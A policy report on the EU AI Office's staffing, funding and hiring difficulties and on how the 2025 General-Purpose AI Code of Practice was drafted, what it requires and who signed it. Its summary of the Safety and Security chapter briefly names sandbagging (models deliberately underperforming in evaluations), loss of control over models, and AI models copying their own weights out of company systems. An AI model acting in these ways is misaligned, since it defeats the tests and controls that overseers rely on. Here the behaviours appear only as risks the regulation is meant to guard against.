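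More staff are due in 2027. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 extra people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. By July 2026 the number had fallen to 38. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes this expansion as already under way. But the official who spoke to Soares called it a proposal that depended on the 2027 EU budget, and Politis reports that the Commission expected about 40 contract posts to become available during 2027. The Omnibus gave the Office its new tasks in July 2026, well before most of the new staff were due to arrive.

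### Two long vacancies

For most of its existence, the Office lacked its two most senior technical staff. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported in June that the Commission had not yet found a head of AI Safety or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission had chosen the Office's other leaders, including Kilian Gross, who had been in charge of AI policy coordination at DG CONNECT, to lead the regulatory unit.

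The Safety unit had no head for 18 months. Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy, was appointed in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The post of scientific adviser took longer still to fill. According to the job advertisement, which Kroet quotes, the adviser would lead on the science of general-purpose AI across the Office, with a focus on testing and evaluating models. The Commission planned at one stage to fill the post from its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued against this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They doubted any serving official had the credentials, and thought a poorly qualified adviser would make it harder to attract other scientists. Applications closed in December 2024. Despite dozens of applications, the post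 was still empty in May 2025, and Bertuzzi found it vacant again that December.

In the summer of 2026 the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. He specialises in verification and control, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system will stay within set limits, and he has applied it to autonomous systems. He will support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission also lists Abate as a member of the Scientific Panel, so the Office seems to have chosen him from the outside experts it had already selected.

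The Safety unit had enough expertise while it waited for the vacancies to be filled. Transformer names three early recruits: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission also hired 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024. But the vacancies probably left the unit with less direction. During those months the Office was overseeing the drafting of the Code of Practice and deciding how to test models, and it had nobody whose main job was to settle scientific disagreements about either.

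### Pay, procedure and nationality

Transformer gives the fullest account of why hiring is slow. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. These salaries are good by the standards of European academia, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's pay scales are too rigid for it to raise an offer to a candidate it particularly wants.

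Hiring also takes several months. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.)

Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who work at American and British developers. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth did not think any rule sets this balance and called it an "implicit political desire", but it still narrows the choice when a unit has only a few dozen posts. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European specialists was already very small. Many leave for the United States, and those who stay tend to prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

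The Commission could remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. No government can match what frontier developers pay, so a higher salary band would help attract only candidates who already want to work in public service. Shortening the hiring procedure would cost little and keep people who have already applied. The citizenship rule is harder to change because it applies to the whole Commission, but the Office can partly work around it with outside experts, since not all members of the Scientific Panel need to be EU citizens.

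Such shortages affect the EU institutions generally. In its budget proposal for 2028 to 2034, the Commission reports a lack of IT security and AI experts and attributes it partly to an earlier 5% staff cut, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The AI Office therefore competes for specialists with other EU bodies as well as with industry.

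### Money

Transformer reports that the Center for Future Generations, the think tank that published Petropoulos and Reddel's article, puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million. The UK institute started with £100 million, about two and a half times as much, but the two sums may not cover the same number of years or the same costs, so the comparison is weak. The gap in money for overseeing models may be wider than the totals suggest, because the UK institute studies advanced AI, while half of the AI Office's staff work on research funding, adoption and other tasks.

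The 2027 budget was not promising for the Office either. In the Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), governments welcomed "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions and proposed cutting €55 million from the Commission's proposal for the Digital Europe Programme, which provided the Office's first operating funds. The programme pays for many other things, so the cut need not fall on the Office, and governments still had to negotiate the budget with Parliament. But if total staffing stays flat, the Commission can add the 38 new people only by taking posts from another department or paying for them out of a spending programme.

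The Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by letting the Commission charge very large platforms an annual fee for their supervision. The AI Act of 2024 created no such fee for model providers, so the Office must compete with other EU priorities for money each year, even though the companies it supervises include some of the richest in the world.

### London and the Digital Services Act team

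In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. The AI Office had just over 125. These totals understate the gap in staff working on advanced AI, because the institute works on advanced AI and most of the Office's staff did not.

| | All staff | Staff in units that oversee or study advanced AI | Technical staff in those units |
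|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, July 2026 | 145 | 72 | at least 20 or so |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2025 | about 250 | about 250 | about 90 |

The figure of 20 is a minimum, because Virkkunen said that most of the 40 or so people in the Safety unit have technical backgrounds, and the Regulation and Compliance unit may have some technical staff too. Even if everyone in the Safety unit were technical, the institute would have had more than twice as many technical staff a year earlier.

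The institute has no law to enforce, so it can put nearly all of its effort into research and testing. The Office has fewer people, even though it also has to write guidance, answer complaints and build cases that will hold up in court. The British government deliberately freed the institute from much of the civil service's procedure. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. The institute's experience suggests that a government can recruit technical staff if it is willing to make exceptions to its own hiring rules.

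The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because it belongs to the same directorate-general and hires under the same staff rules. Christoph writes that this team was larger and had experience from years of competition enforcement, but gives no number. In June 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen 2025) mentioned a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of that year. This probably refers to the Digital Services Act team, since the AI Office was much smaller. If so, the Commission planned to have almost three times as many people working on online platforms as the AI Office's two enforcement units had in July 2026. It would also mean that the Commission can build a large enforcement team under its ordinary hiring rules when it has the money and makes the work a priority. The AI Office might not be able to grow as fast, though, because people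 who can evaluate a frontier model are harder to find than lawyers and platform specialists.

### How many people would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate, and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this figure without the calculation behind it. Such an estimate depends mostly on assumptions, such as how many models will carry systemic risk in 2030 and how often the Office will test them itself, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

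Other figures suggest that a target of 160 staff by the end of 2030 is at least plausible. The two enforcement units had 72 people in July 2026. If all 38 of the proposed posts go to them, they will have 110 by the end of 2027 and will need another 50 over the following three years. That is slower growth than the Office as a whole managed in its first two years. The target looks much more ambitious if it counts only people who work on models, because some staff in both units will work on AI systems. Voss had called for more than 200 people to implement the Act in 2025 alone. A year after his deadline, the Office had about a third of that number in its enforcement units.

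By September 2026 Voss had shifted his criticism from staff numbers to the Commission's working methods. According to Uuk's summary, he said after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents that these methods did not suit a technology that changes this fast, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism was not routine opposition. If he is right about the methods, extra staff would solve only part of the problem, because an office with twice as many people would still need formal Commission decisions for its most intrusive measures.

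The Commission's defenders can reply that the Office can draw on outside help. In her answer to Parliament, Virkkunen pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to the Office's coming enforcement powers. The Office also has the Scientific Panel and can bring in outside evaluators under Article 92. These experts can supply knowledge of biology or hacking that a small unit could not keep on staff. But Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the Office's own staff. The Office also needs its own people to decide what an evaluator should look for and judge whether the results are sound.

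The other reply is that the law puts most of the work on the companies. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), EU officials insist that the Act is strong enough because it forces developers to assess and reduce risks themselves, under threat of heavy fines or bans. This helps because a provider knows its model far better than any regulator could, and it pays for its own tests. A small office can supervise a large industry this way, much as tax authorities rely on companies to prepare their own accounts.

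The comparison with tax also shows the limit of the argument, because companies' accounts are only reliable if they expect someone to check them. The provider must produce the safety assessment, but the Commission must prove a breach before it can impose a fine. To do that, its staff must be able to recognise a test that was too easy or a risk that the company left out. If ten providers had models with systemic risk, the Safety unit's 38 people would come to fewer than four per provider, and they would have to read every report, follow new releases and investigate incidents. Touzet concludes from this shortage that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models and begin with areas such as cyber risk, without waiting for a major incident. With its present staff, the Office could probably examine only two or three companies closely at a time, so it would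 need the others to expect that they might be examined next.

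## How the 2025 Code of Practice was written and what it requires

The AI Act sets duties for the most capable models but does not specify which tests are good enough or how low a risk must be. In other areas of EU product law, companies find such details in harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, these standards were still a few years off for general-purpose models when the duties began to apply in August 2025.

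Article 56 of the Act provided for a code of practice as a stopgap, due by 2 May 2025. The Code offers less legal certainty than a standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### The drafting

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, as the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) records. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics, campaign groups, and rightsholders such as authors and publishers. One working group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and three covered models with systemic risk.

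The Office organised the work and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups. These experts wrote each draft. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs from 23 October 2024, because the Code was mainly addressed to them.

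This extended the delegation in the Act. Parliament and the governments had given the Commission the job of supervising models, and 13 people it had chosen were now working out what the law would mean in practice. Governments followed the drafting through the AI Board. At its meeting on 24 March 2025, members welcomed the changes in the latest draft, but several wanted more consultation of member states and more time for it, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

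The chairs were short of time too. In their first draft, which the European Commission released in November 2024, they called the text "light in detail". In the second, released on 19 December, they warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, since the chairs might not have reached them yet (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). The third draft, released on 11 March 2025, contained 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The final Code divides 12 commitments, 10 of them for models with systemic risk, into 40 more detailed measures.

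The May deadline passed without a final text. By then, a new Commission had taken office after the Act's adoption and wanted to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive in AI, and several European industries were calling for a pause in applying the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April that the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to push back against the Code.

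On 25 June the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and more than 40 academics and organisations sent a letter warning against giving in to industry. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, describes the letter in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. It also reports that the workshops planned for 2 and 3 July would present copyright provisions that nobody had circulated during the nine months of drafting.

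The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the drafting process involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

The Commission's endorsement of the Code in August 2025 left it voluntary. The Commission could have gone further under Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, by formally approving the Code and giving it "general validity within the Union". A committee of national representatives could have blocked formal approval by a qualified majority, whereas the endorsement did not need the committee's consent.

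### Transparency and copyright

The Transparency chapter turns the Act's documentation duties into a form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers record a model's architecture and size, its licence, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. They keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model receive the parts meant for them, and providers must normally answer their further questions within 14 days.

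The Office sees the form only if it asks. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the Office must state the legal basis for each request and ask only for items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks. Signatories need to publish only their contact details. CAIDP objected to this minimal publication requirement in the third draft, but the final version kept it and only encourages providers to consider publishing more.

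The Copyright chapter rests on an EU rule that lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Signatories agree not to get around paywalls and to avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. The crawlers they use to collect web pages must obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers should not visit. Signatories must also respect other widely used machine-readable opt-outs, take steps to stop models reproducing protected works, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

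Robots.txt was a controversial choice because its designers did not have AI training in mind. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders found it too limited but could not agree on a replacement. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that it was still undecided which other opt-outs count in December 2025, when the Commission consulted on the question.

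Successive drafts cut the copyright measures from eleven to six and finally to five. Rightsholders lost the most on data that developers obtain from others. The second draft expected developers to check whether such datasets complied with copyright law and to document the assurances they received, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still had a separate measure on content that signatories had not crawled themselves. The final copyright chapter only notes that copyright law continues to apply to such content.

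The rules on copyright-infringing output were loosened and then tightened during drafting. The second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, where a model fits its training material so closely that it can reproduce it. The third replaced these measures with "reasonable efforts", which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called "a welcome relief", and covered only systems that infringe repeatedly. The final version dropped the word "repeatedly" and requires "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, but rightsholders were still dissatisfied.

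### The Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote it assuming that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under the first commitment, a provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses risks, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The framework must include an estimate of when the provider will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. The provider reviews the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if something undermines it.

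**Finding and analysing risks.** The second commitment covers the identification of risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

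The provider must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. It then writes scenarios of how each risk it identifies could cause harm.

The third commitment requires the provider to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using model evaluations and other evidence. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. The chapter says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

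Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more capable or risky than an earlier model with acceptable risks, or the provider searches early and still finds nobody qualified. An early search could be a public call lasting 20 working days. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, a provider might be able to use the second exception quite often, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

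After release, providers must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. Providers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

**Acceptable risk and safeguards.** Under the fourth commitment, a provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable by the criteria in the provider's own framework. If the risks are too high, the provider must reduce them and assess the model again, and if necessary hold back or withdraw it.

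The fifth commitment covers safety measures, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, or initially giving access only to vetted users. These measures must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

The sixth covers security, mainly against theft of the model's weights. Defences must at least withstand a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack tools. They must also protect against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. This minimum does not mention hostile governments, but providers must also consider any other attackers they expect.

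The seventh commitment requires a model report, which gives the Office most of its evidence. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The provider must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

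The Office receives all of this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. American law could therefore keep some information about American models from the EU regulator, even when the developer is willing to share it.

The eighth commitment requires clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. One way to meet it is to have a senior executive monitor risk without also running research or products. The tenth requires providers to keep records. They must also publish summaries, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

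The Code's ninth commitment sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act requires providers to do "without undue delay". The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
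| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly harm could spread more than how serious it is, since a provider has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cyberattack. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A near miss has no separate deadline. The provider may have to revise its model report or framework in response, but the Office could learn of a near miss much later than it would of an actual incident.

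### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer that has never had a model in the systemic-risk class realises on 1 February 2027 that its next model will exceed 10^25 operations. It plans to release the model on 1 September. The table combines the notification duty in the Act with the deadlines in the Code.

| Date | Step | What the Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission | Notice of a model with systemic risk |
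| 15 March | Last day to approve the framework internally | The unredacted framework, by 22 March |
| June to August | Full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | Nothing automatically |
| 1 September | Release | The model report |
| 1 March 2028 | Six months after release | An updated report, if the model has changed and is still among the developer's most capable |
| 1 September 2028 | Last day for the annual review of the framework | Any updated version, within five working days of its approval |

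During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after using a certain amount of computing power. The Code does not require it to send the results to the Office at that stage. If the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept a short interim report at release, with the full version due within 15 working days, by 22 September in this example.

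Now suppose the developer learns on 4 October 2027 that criminals have used the model in a serious breach of a hospital's network. The developer should send the Office a first report by 9 October, or by 6 October if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, which is critical infrastructure. If the developer resolves the incident on 30 November, its final report is due by 29 January 2028.

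The Office learns about the model more than six months before release, and a little over five months before release it learns how the developer intends to judge the model. But it may not see the evidence until customers can already use the model. The Code does not create a licensing system, and if the Office wants to examine the results earlier, it has to ask for them.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

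The Code leaves each provider to decide the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The provider does this by defining risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The provider must explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable, and must add a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures.

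There are good reasons to leave this to companies. They know their models best, and the science is changing so fast that a threshold fixed in 2025 could have been useless a year later. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, and 13 appointed experts would have had little basis for choosing one. Written criteria also help the Office, because a developer that has committed to a threshold will find it harder to argue later that a model that crossed it is safe to release.

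A provider assesses the risk of its own model and loses money if it rates that risk too high. Two providers can also reach different conclusions about the same ability. One might hold back a model that breaks into a test network in one attempt out of ten, while another might hold it back only if it succeeds in half. Both thresholds are measurable, and both companies could write a justification. A provider whose model reaches the highest risk tier it has defined can add a higher one and argue that better safeguards make the new level acceptable.

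The chapter limits this freedom by requiring the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so a company with much looser thresholds than its competitors would have trouble defending them. This requirement is less effective if all the companies loosen their thresholds together. The chapter defines best practice as what is accepted among providers. The state of the art has to go beyond this, but the same few companies do much of the research that determines it.

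On balance, self-set thresholds are reasonable while nobody can measure these risks well, but only if the Office challenges weak justifications. The chairs recognised how much work that would be, and in their statement urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people. A year later, the unit had 38. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the class limited to the most advanced ones.

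### Too weak or too strict?

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to express "grave concern", arguing that the drafts were narrowing a law that Parliament and the governments had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). In April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued that large technology companies had weakened the Code. They cited lobbying documents and interviews with insiders, according to the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In June the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted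 consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

The drafts support part of this. Besides the cuts to copyright, the third draft narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation and removed key performance indicators, which would have given the Office more specific measures to check, according to a LexisNexis summary. It also moved risks to fundamental rights to an optional list. The drafters argued that other laws, such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, dealt with these risks better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws did not cover the risks arising from the models themselves.

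The final text partly reversed this change. Providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they need to act only on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A provider could therefore take no action on discrimination that a much weaker model would produce just as readily, however many people it affected.

The safety provisions are harder to describe as diluted. The final chapter includes unredacted reports, outside testing of models without their usual safeguards, and a two-day deadline for reporting incidents, all of which developers had little commercial reason to want. Not every critic of the third draft wanted a longer list of risks, either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, disliked the reduced transparency but also objected to making it compulsory to assess two of the more contested risks. The disappearance of a provision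 does not prove that lobbying removed it, since the chairs also had to write a code that companies would sign.

Some developers and technology companies made the opposite complaint, that the Code goes beyond the Act. The Commission maintains in its questions and answers that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have.

Formally the Commission is right, because a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. But several commitments go beyond the wording of Articles 53 and 55, which do not require providers to use outside evaluators, send the Office a report at release, update it every six months or describe their plans for the next half-year. Some additions are easy to defend as ways of carrying out a vague duty. A deadline in days makes "without undue delay" specific, and outside testing makes an evaluation more likely to be sound. The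 rules on how a company divides responsibility among its executives are harder to defend this way, because a provider could organise itself differently and still control its risks.

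## Which developers signed the Code, and what signing changes

By 9 September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice, and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the 21 full signatories:

- developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI;
- other large developers and software companies: Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and ServiceNow;
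- smaller or more specialised companies: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Four frontier developers, including xAI, have accepted the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter may also apply to a few other signatories, since Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral train large models too. It contains 10 of the Code's 12 commitments, and these have little practical effect on most of the remaining signatories. A company without a systemic-risk model may still choose to follow the chapter, but the European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

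The list has shrunk since spring 2026. Kroet reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, not counting xAI. By 1 August 2026 the Commission had added AI Studio Delta to its page and removed eight names: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

No major developer left, and the page gives no reason for the change. The eight companies may have withdrawn, which a signatory can do at any time, or the Commission may have removed firms that had no general-purpose model. The Commission accepts signatures from companies that might become providers in future, so some of the eight could have signed without having a model. Both explanations fit the timing, because enforcement was about to begin and small firms had a reason to check whether the Act applied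 to them.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He also pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition, which 40 large businesses had signed. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes his complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

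Kaplan had a point about scope, since several of the Code's measures go beyond the wording of the Act. His argument about uncertainty is weaker. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance with the law, but a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission that some other method is good enough, and that route is probably less certain.

Meta does not seem to have changed its mind about the Code. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) still describes the company as having declined it. Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of a less capable model, Muse Spark Open, and kept Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer,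 said the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models".

Because Muse Wonder is closed, the Act's open-source exemption does not apply, and Meta must show that it meets more obligations without relying on the Code. If the model also carries systemic risk, Meta has the same obligations to the Commission as Anthropic and Google, but has to propose its own way of showing compliance.

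Meta does sign some voluntary commitments. On 28 July 2026 it announced that it was signing a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, five days before the corresponding legal duties took effect, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). That code requires watermarks and detection tools and does not cover how a company tests a frontier model. In September Meta also joined a White House pledge on AI safety, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta therefore seems to object more to the 2025 Code's requirements than to voluntary codes or the Commission's involvement in them.

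xAI objected to only part of the Code. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions overreach and considered other requirements harmful to innovation. The Commission allows companies to sign individual chapters, so xAI can use the Code to show that it manages systemic risks properly, but must show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties in some other way. It was still in this position in September 2026.

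None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list. At least one of them wants European customers. Constantin reports that Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. The Act applies to Chinese companies that place models on the EU market whether they sign or not. But the open-source exemption can already spare those that publish their weights much of the documentation, so the Transparency chapter offers them little. A company with few staff or assets in Europe may also worry less about the Commission's opinion of it.

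The Code covers most of the leading American and European developers and none of the leading Chinese ones. This is a serious gap for a regulator concerned with open models, which no provider can fully withdraw once released.

### What a signature does in law

By signing, a provider tells the Commission how it intends to meet its existing duties. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". Articles 53 and 55 apply equally to Google, which signed, and Meta, which did not, with the same maximum fines. The Commission can still question a signatory, evaluate its model or open a case against it.

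Signing the Code does not make it legally binding. Suppose a provider spends 12 working days on an evaluation for which the Code describes at least 20 as appropriate. The Office can ask a signatory why it departed from the Code, or a non-signatory why it thinks 12 days were enough. In either case, the Commission could fine the provider for inadequate testing only after proving a breach of the Act, which requires evaluation but does not specify a number of days.

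| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55, where they apply | The same |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By reporting its own measures and explaining why they are adequate |
| What the Commission looks at | Mainly whether the company keeps to the Code | The company's own measures, probably in more detail |
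| Setting a fine | The Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account | The company has no such commitments to cite |

In practice, signing affects how much scrutiny a provider can expect from the European Commission. In its answers on signing, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and warns that other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It argues that it will know less about how those companies comply and will need more detail. It suggests that they do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the Code.

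This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it makes refusing the Code less useful than it looks. A company that rejects the Code because it goes too far may still have to explain, measure by measure, how its own practice differs. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, interprets the August 2026 requests similarly in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In his reading, the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by another route.

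The Commission can request only information it needs to assess compliance, so it cannot send extra requests simply to punish a company for refusing to sign. Its staff also have to read the answers, so they could examine Meta closely but would struggle if ten large developers refused at once. The promise of lighter supervision therefore depends partly on most developers signing.

In answers it gave in 2025, the Commission also acknowledged that signatories could not put every measure in place at once, especially in cybersecurity, and said it would treat those still working on the measures as acting in good faith. It set no end date for this leniency in those answers. The longer a company has been a signatory, the harder it will be for it to answer an accusation of neglecting a measure by saying it is still working on it.

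Signing commits a company only to the current version of the Code. The Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update, so developers can reject a stricter version. This gives the Office a reason to keep revisions acceptable to them. The duties in the Act are much harder to escape, because a company would have to either persuade lawmakers to change them or stop offering its models in the EU.

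### The Signatory Taskforce

In February 2026, the AI Office and the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories at the time. Most of them joined the taskforce, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the meeting covered the Code's Safety and Security chapter and its Copyright chapter. The Office discussed how information about how people use models and how models behave in practice could add to the tests developers run before release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks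 and copyright transparency* adds that the agenda included transparency about web crawling and rightsholders' opt-outs.

Such meetings are useful because much of the Code depends on words like "appropriate", and developers would rather learn what the Office means by them before a dispute arises. If each company had to ask separately, some might get more lenient answers than others.

But the taskforce consists only of the AI Office and companies it supervises. Rightsholders are not members, although they helped draft the Code and have a direct interest in what counts as respecting an opt-out. Meta is not a member either, although an interpretation agreed in the taskforce could influence how the Office judges Meta's measures. The Office can reduce this problem by publishing its interpretations and the reasons for them.

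Some of this guidance is already public. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the Code's eighth commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study examines four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that these arrangements work (assurance). It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a checklist.

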